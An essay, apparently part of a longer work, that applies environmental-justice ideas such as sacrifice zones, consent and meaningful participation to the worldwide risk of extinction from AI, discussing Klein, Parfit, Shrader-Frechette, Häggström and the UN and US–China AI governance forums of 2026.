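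The first nuclear test, in New Mexico in July 1945, involved both a local danger and one shared by everyone. Beforehand, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They calculated that it would not, and the test went ahead. Fallout then drifted over ranches and villages whose residents had received no warning. These residents could point to people upwind who were safe and say that the government had accepted harm to them but not to others. No one could have made that complaint about atmospheric ignition, which would have killed the villagers, the physicists and the people of Bikini at the same time.

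### "We are all in the sacrifice zone now"

Some writers nevertheless apply "sacrifice zone" to the whole planet. The best known is the Canadian journalist Naomi Klein, who argued in *This Changes Everything* (2014) that rich countries had long accepted fossil fuels because the worst damage happened in poor, remote places with little political power. She thought companies had broken this bargain by drilling almost everywhere. More than 15 million Americans lived within a mile of a well drilled since 2000, and about half of Britain was under consideration for fracking, which releases gas by forcing fluid into rock. Even the head of Exxon joined a lawsuit against fracking-related activity near his $5 million home in Texas. The number of rail cars carrying oil in the United States had risen from 9,500 in 2008 to an estimated 400,000 in 2013, and in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, an oil train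 exploded and killed 47 people.

Klein concluded that "we are all in the sacrifice zone now", but she did not mean it quite literally. On the previous page, she warned that the damage was still far from equal and that poor countries and communities of colour remained at much greater risk. Her examples show that drilling had reached many people who used to be safe, but not everyone. To include everyone else, she relied on climate change, whose effects nobody can entirely avoid. Applied to climate change, the phrase means that everyone is exposed, but it does not specify who is sacrificed for whom.

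The exaggeration had a political purpose. Klein hoped that ranchers, suburban families and Indigenous communities along the same pipeline would become allies once they saw they faced the same threat. Common Dreams (2014) reported the line as a source of hope because more people in harm's way meant more people willing to resist. Her argument resembles Chakrabarty's appeal to the self-interest of the rich, and it works only as long as the privileged allies don't settle for moving the pipeline elsewhere.

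United Nations experts have used the term in similar ways. In May 2022 Boyd and three colleagues warned in a joint statement, the United Nations' *Environment* (2022), that "the planet is at risk of becoming a human sacrifice zone". UN Geneva then used the phrase in the headline of *Do more for environment or risk planet becoming ‘human sacrifice zone’* (2022). The experts were describing where toxic pollution, climate change and species loss might lead, and they still reserved the term for particular communities when they wrote about the present.

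Later that year, another Special Rapporteur, E. Tendayi Achiume, showed that the term can apply worldwide without covering everyone. *Ecological Crisis, Climate Justice and Racial Justice* (Achiume, 2022) describes "racial sacrifice zones" around the world, in which racially, ethnically and nationally marginalised groups bear the worst of pollution and climate change.

Writers who apply "sacrifice zone" to AI mostly seem to mean the areas around data centres. Tyndal (2025), in *The AI Bubble and the Sacrifice Zone*, accuses technology companies of treating Boxtown and his own community of Roxbury, in Boston, as sacrifice zones. He wants a moratorium on data centres in such communities and a say for residents in planning. He also claims that people in Boxtown started "dying faster" after xAI arrived, but he cites no evidence, and the air measurements near the first site are too weak to support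 the claim. He still uses the term literally, for a place where residents bear the pollution and companies profit. People who write about extinction do not seem to have widely adopted the idea of humanity as a sacrifice zone for AI.

### A zone with nobody outside it

If everyone lives in a sacrifice zone, the term can't help a government decide whether to clean up Kabwe or Geneva first. It also loses much of its force as an accusation. Residents of Cancer Alley use it to say that other people's comfort depends on harming them. Saying that everyone lives in a sacrifice zone could easily imply that nobody in particular is to blame. Malm and Hornborg raised this objection to attributing climate change to the human species.

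De Bruyn (2023), in *Introduction*, an essay on sacrifice zones in literature, considers a related warning from Imre Szeman and Jennifer Wenzel about "extractivism", the habit of taking resources without regard for what is left. They feared that scholars who see extractivism everywhere would lose more in precision than they gained by noticing similarities. De Bruyn replies that a very narrow definition can be just as misleading, because it hides real connections between damaged places. He reads Klein as implying that we all live in some version of the sacrifice zone, but he adds that people should not overlook differences in exposure.

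That compromise works for pollution and climate change, where people's exposure still differs. It doesn't help with extinction, because everyone would be equally exposed.

People who create a risk can wrong others even when everyone is exposed to it. A drunk driver wrongs his passengers whether or not anyone outside the car benefits. Likewise, bystanders can accuse AI developers of recklessness without claiming to live in a sacrifice zone. The accusation is clearer without that claim because it depends on what the developers did, not on where anyone lives. Calling the Earth a sacrifice zone would add little unless some people benefited without being exposed to the risk.

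### People in the future

The people who benefit may be separated from the victims by time rather than distance. On this view, everyone alive now belongs to the abundance zone because they receive today's profits, while the sacrifice zone consists of future people. They would lose their existence in an extinction, or much of their inheritance in a survivable catastrophe, and they can take no part in the decision. Boyd already mentions future generations briefly among those whom sacrifice zones harm.

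Future people are also easy to treat as expendable. Economists often discount future costs, giving them less weight the later they occur. An analyst who discounted deaths at 5% a year would treat 131 deaths a century from now as no worse than one death today.

Future people would benefit enormously if AI succeeded, perhaps more than anyone alive now, though they have little reason to want it soon. If humanity could last another 10,000 years, a ten-year delay would deprive later generations of AI's benefits for about 0.1% of that time, so they would gain from the delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.1 percentage points. But a patient who will die within ten years would lose everything that AI might have offered. If the living are sacrificing future people, they are probably doing so by building AI too quickly, rather than by building it at all.

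Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong people who never exist. Wronging someone usually means making her worse off than she would have been or violating her rights. Someone who is never conceived has no well-being to reduce or rights to violate. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. If preventing a life could wrong the person who would have lived it, a couple who decided against a fourth child would have wronged that child, which hardly anyone believes.

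However, most people think it would be wrong, for the child's own sake, to conceive a child who was certain to live in agony. If a terrible life can be bad for the person who lives it, a good life can presumably be good for that person, so preventing it looks like a loss to somebody. Defenders of Narveson's view reply that the suffering child would exist and could complain, while a child who is never conceived could not.

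In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1% could rebuild a civilisation that might last for a very long time. He expected most people to disagree. On Parfit's view, an outcome can be worse even if it is not worse for any particular person. This gives us a powerful reason to prevent extinction, but it doesn't identify a burdened group. Environmental justice is about what some people do to others, so it is hard to apply to a loss that has no victim.

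People born after a survivable catastrophe might inherit ruined cities and poisoned land, but Parfit's non-identity problem complicates any claim that they were harmed. Large changes in technology affect who meets whom and when they have children. If developers had stopped building the AI, a woman born into the ruins in 2100 would probably never have existed, because her parents would have had different children or never met. As long as her life is worth living, she can't claim that the developers made her worse off.

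She would still have a complaint about disproportionate burden, which depends only on comparing her life with the lives of the people who took the profits, not on how she would have fared in another world. She could also appeal to the minimum of safety that everyone is owed under environmental justice, since poisoned water falls below it whatever the alternative was. But she could not rely on the comparison with a world without AI, which works well for people alive today.

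An extinction could kill many people who have not yet been born. At about 130 million births a year, nearly four billion people will be born over the next thirty years. If AI killed everyone at the end of that period, most of them would be among the dead, although they were not alive when developers made the early decisions and profits. Someone who buries a bomb with a thirty-year timer wrongs the five-year-old it kills, even though she did not exist when he buried it. Developers could not defend themselves by saying that a victim of AI owed her existence to the AI boom, just as parents may not kill a child because they gave her life.

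## Does everyone exposed have a claim to a say?

People can claim a say in decisions about the hazards they face even when everyone faces the same hazard. If a town council approved an incinerator that would poison every resident equally, councillors included, the residents could still complain that nobody had asked them. People exposed to a risk of extinction can make the same complaint, though it is harder to say what asking eight billion people would involve.

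### From a town hall to the whole world

For many years the US Environmental Protection Agency defined environmental justice as fair treatment and "meaningful involvement". The second part required that people have a chance to take part in decisions that might affect their health or surroundings, that officials seek them out and consider their concerns, and that their input be able to influence the result. At a local facility, this means notice, information, a hearing and some power over the decision. Warren County's residents had almost no power over the decision, even though they got a hearing.

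Ellerbrock (2018) derives a similar demand from subsidiarity, the principle that people who have to live with a decision should make it, or at least have a real part in making it. Ellerbrock adds that technical language can intimidate less educated residents, so a hearing open to anyone can still exclude them.

| | At a landfill | For a worldwide AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Officials announce the plan before they buy the land | Developers announce the most dangerous projects before they start |
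| Information | Residents see studies of the risks and alternatives | Scientists in every country see test results and accident reports |
| Hearing | A public meeting near the site | National hearings, a world forum or assemblies chosen by lot |
| Power | An agency can refuse the permit | A regulator or treaty body can stop a project |

Notice is probably the easiest of the four, although 2.2 billion people are still offline, according to a United Nations figure cited in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A hearing has to work through representatives or a sample, because if everyone on Earth spoke for one minute in turn, it would last about 15,000 years. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn by lot worldwide would include roughly 180 Indians, 170 Chinese and 40 Americans. Organisers tried something similar in 2021, when they chose 100 people by lottery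 to discuss climate change before the United Nations summit in Glasgow, though the governments at the summit were free to ignore them.

The hardest part of giving everyone exposed a say is that no authority has the power to refuse a permit for a danger to the whole world, the way a state agency can refuse one for a landfill.

### Who has to justify the inequality

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette has written at length about consent to environmental hazards. In *Human Rights and Duties to Alleviate Environmental Injustice* (2007), she writes that environmental injustice occurs when children, poor people, minorities or other subgroups bear disproportionate burdens of seriously harmful pollution. By that definition, extinction risk is not an environmental injustice, because it burdens no subgroup more than others.

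Her 2002 book on environmental justice defended a broader idea, the principle of prima facie political equality, under which equality is the starting point and anyone who wants to treat people unequally has to justify it. In a review of the book in *Environmental Justice*, McShane distinguishes two parts of the principle. The first concerns how people share benefits and burdens, and the second concerns participation, which would give people at risk the same rights to consent, due process and compensation that medical patients have.

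An equal risk of extinction passes the first part, if we set aside who gets the benefits. It fails the second, because only a few executives and officials decide. Shrader-Frechette's principle requires those few to justify having that power, even though they run the same risk. They might cite their expertise, which is a good reason to let developers choose how to build a system but doesn't entitle them to decide how much danger other people should accept. Similarly, a patient decides whether to have an operation, even though the surgeon understands it better.

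Shrader-Frechette holds that consent is valid only if people have all the relevant information, can understand it, are free from coercion and are competent to decide. She found that the planners of a uranium enrichment plant in rural Louisiana had failed to meet these conditions. Residents did not learn how the company was choosing a site or what the alternatives were, and some of the communities most likely to suffer had no part in the process. She also thought the area's poverty was severe enough to count as coercion.

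The condition about information is unusually hard to apply to AI, because nobody knows how large the risk is. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a United Nations panel on AI, said in July 2026 that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. People can still consent to a risk of unknown size. Volunteers in the first trial of a new drug do this, and their consent is valid if the doctors tell them that nobody has measured the risk.

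McShane complains that the book never explains what an "equal opportunity for consideration" means. The omission may matter little in a dispute over one plant, but it matters a lot when a decision affects the whole world. If every country had one vote, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would count as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion, whereas Tuvalu would hardly count if every person had one vote.

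Political theorists have a related idea, the all-affected principle. As Robert Dahl stated it in 1970, everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. The usual difficulty is working out who is affected. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that a consistent version would have to include everyone a decision might affect, which would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything. That looks absurd for a decision about a local road, but a decision about extinction risk may in fact affect everybody, so one of the main objections to the principle does not apply there.

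Some theorists would give people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. A child with 70 years ahead might then count seven times as much as a pensioner with ten. But a sick person who hopes AI will bring a cure also has a lot at stake, and no formula for comparing that stake with the child's is likely to satisfy both people.

### Häggström's taxi

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström applies the question of consent to AI companies in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to open. The driver asks his three passengers, all from one family, whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so they would refuse.

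Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release the model GPT-5. He thinks three differences gave Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk from GPT-5, the stakes were vastly greater, and the driver, unlike Altman, at least asked. The difference in stakes is the most debatable reason, because the possible benefits of AI are also far greater than five minutes saved. A passenger might accept a 1% risk if the taxi were taking her to a hospital, though she would still expect the driver to ask.

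He doesn't demand zero risk, which no activity could achieve. He would ignore a probability of 10⁻³⁰, since even crossing a street might start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that number seriously, though he doubts that anyone should rely entirely on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

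The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue. His own is 2%. Häggström doesn't give his, but he puts the actual risk well into double-digit percentages and says that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. He also warns against applying the parameter to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

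People's Faust parameters differ, so a society also has to decide whose parameter sets the limit. Suppose five people would accept risks of up to 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%. If each of them has a veto, the limit is 0.1%. If a majority decides, it is 2%, because three of the five would accept that much and only two would accept more. If the fifth person runs the company and decides alone, the limit is 20%, which is 200 times the limit under a veto for the same five people.

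### If everyone had a veto

Requiring unanimous consent would block almost any large technology. If one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Häggström accepts this, and cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that nothing short of a right to opt out should be called informed consent. Häggström concludes that the medical model does not suit engineering projects that affect whole societies. He asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. He wrote in 2025 that neither condition was met.

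People who vote against a risk and lose are still exposed to it. Ellerbrock remarks that minorities often experience democracy as "three wolves and a lamb voting on lunch", for example when elected officials choose where to put an incinerator. Extinction would kill the majority too, but a majority can still vote for a gamble whose benefits go mainly to itself. A fair vote on the risk would therefore also have to cover how people share the gains.

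### The people who would pay for a delay

Stopping AI development also affects people who never agreed to stop. Aaronson defends his 2% by pointing out that AI might help humanity avoid some of the other threats to its survival. A patient with a fatal disease could add that nobody asked her whether she was willing to wait for a cure. The objection to building AI without consent may therefore seem to apply equally to halting it.

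One reply relies on the difference between endangering people and failing to help them. A developer who stops does not make the patient ill. The patient may have a strong claim to medical research, but it doesn't follow that she has a claim to research that might kill her neighbours. People who think that only consequences matter will reject the distinction between endangering and failing to help. A government that banned AI would also be doing more than failing to help her, because it would actively prevent others from doing so.

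A second reply is that voters can end a delay next year if they change their minds, while nobody can reverse an extinction. This is a good argument for caution, but it won't comfort the patient, who may die before the delay ends.

The objection is strongest against the view that consent alone can settle whether to build AI, because going ahead and stopping both impose something on people who object. It is much weaker against a demand for participation. If both choices put lives at risk, the patient and the healthy bystander have equally good reasons to want a say, and a company's board has no special right to decide for them.

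### Can governments consent for their citizens?

Elected governments approve nuclear power stations and chemical plants without asking every citizen, and most people accept their right to do so. Governments could perhaps consent to the risk from AI in the same way if they all had a say, but very few have any power over the companies that build the most capable systems. The American government could regulate most of these companies, but its voters are a small minority of the people at risk. It can't consent on behalf of a farmer in Malawi, just as the county next to Warren County couldn't have consented on behalf of Afton. Many people also live under governments that they can't vote out.

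Governments don't always want what other groups want, either. Before the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions from around the world. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) first, while most other groups put safety first. The people who send submissions are not a fair sample of the public, and a poor country's government may be right that its citizens need electricity and computers more urgently than safety rules. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat a government's agreement as proof that its people agree.

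### Who has a say at the end of 2026

| Forum | Who takes part | Who is absent | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from every region | Governments as members | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and civil society | No UN member, by right | None |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | The other 191 UN members | Large, if both agree to use it |
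| White House accord | President Trump and six American companies | All other governments | Voluntary promises |

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel, which assesses AI's opportunities and risks but makes no rules. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The other 72 of the 193 members recorded no vote. The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the organisation's mandate. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, asked that they be fairly included in shaping how the world governs AI.

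The panel's first report shows that many countries could do little with a seat alone. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, as dpa-AFX reported. Many developing countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). By Shrader-Frechette's standards, these countries lack information, and those that come to rely on foreign AI for hospitals or schools may not be entirely free to refuse it.

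The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and gave every government an equal seat. Komaitis (2026) writes in *The Internet Had a North Star* that the United States and China were "technically in the room" but reluctant to make collective commitments. Stokel-Walker reports that someone asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, how poorer countries could get real power over AI's rules instead of "a performative seat at the table". She answered that agreement among 193 states is almost impossible. In the same week, the United Nations launched a separate AI commission of more than 40 people, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. An open letter pointed out that none of its members represents civil society or universities.

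The United States and China, the two governments with the most power over AI developers, talk mainly to each other. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to both governments' statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

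Talks between the United States and China on AI risk could protect everyone, but nearly four fifths of the world's people live in other countries. India, Brazil, Nigeria and the whole European Union have no seat at the talks, and they can't make the two powers accept a lower limit on risk than those two would choose for themselves.

A wider agreement with binding rules looks unlikely for now. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could restrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China has its own international project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based there. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed its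 founding agreement in Shanghai in July. The United States was not among them.

The White House accord of September 2026 is narrower still. Its signers were the American president and the heads of companies that profit from AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce the promises.

### What people say when someone asks them

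Opinion polls are the closest thing so far to a worldwide hearing on AI. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries, including more than 28,000 outside the United States, how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

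Pew also asked people how much they trusted different governments to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. So people abroad have the least trust in the two governments with the most influence over AI.

These questions were about AI in daily life, so the answers don't show what risk of extinction people would accept. Häggström believes that a "silent majority", at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. He cites two articles about polls of Americans and Britons, who together make up about 5% of the world's people. A poll also falls well short of meaningful involvement, because the people who answer it may know little about the subject and have no power over what happens next.

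### Standing without a community

Catastrophic AI risk threatens everyone, so everyone has a reason to demand a say, and nobody can dismiss a critic as an outsider. An AI developer can't tell critics that the risk of extinction is none of their business, the way a landfill developer can tell a protester from another state that the landfill is none of hers.

In court, the fact that everyone shares the risk can count against a bystander. American judges usually require a plaintiff to show a particular injury, and they often turn away complaints that the whole public shares. In 2007 the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue over climate change even though the danger was widely shared, but the state could show that it was losing its own coastline. A bystander who sued over extinction risk would have no comparable injury to show.

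Universal exposure also makes it harder to organise. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake usually organise better than large ones, because in a large group each member can leave the work to others. Suppose a worldwide campaign would cut the risk of extinction from 3% to 2%, and one more supporter raised its chance of success by one in 100 million. If she had 40 years left, joining would add about an eighth of a second to her life expectancy. Across eight billion people, her joining would save 0.8 lives on average. She therefore has almost no selfish reason to join but an excellent altruistic one, though acting on it means trusting a calculation about strangers. The residents of Afton, by contrast, knew one another and could see where the trucks were going. AI developers are also a small group with a lot at stake,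 so Olson's theory predicts that they will be much better organised than the public.

People have sometimes organised against a danger they shared with nearly everyone. In 1961 tens of thousands of American women demonstrated against nuclear tests, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. Scientists were finding radioactive strontium from the tests in milk and in children's teeth, which gave the campaigners a kind of evidence that people campaigning against extinction risk can't have.

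Shrader-Frechette argues that citizens who have taken part in, or benefited from, institutions that help cause serious environmental injustice must either stop taking part or help reform them. Her argument concerns pollution that falls on particular groups, but it extends naturally to unequal power over a shared danger. An American who uses AI every day, owns shares in the companies and can vote for the politicians who regulate them would then have a duty to help the farmer in Malawi get a say.
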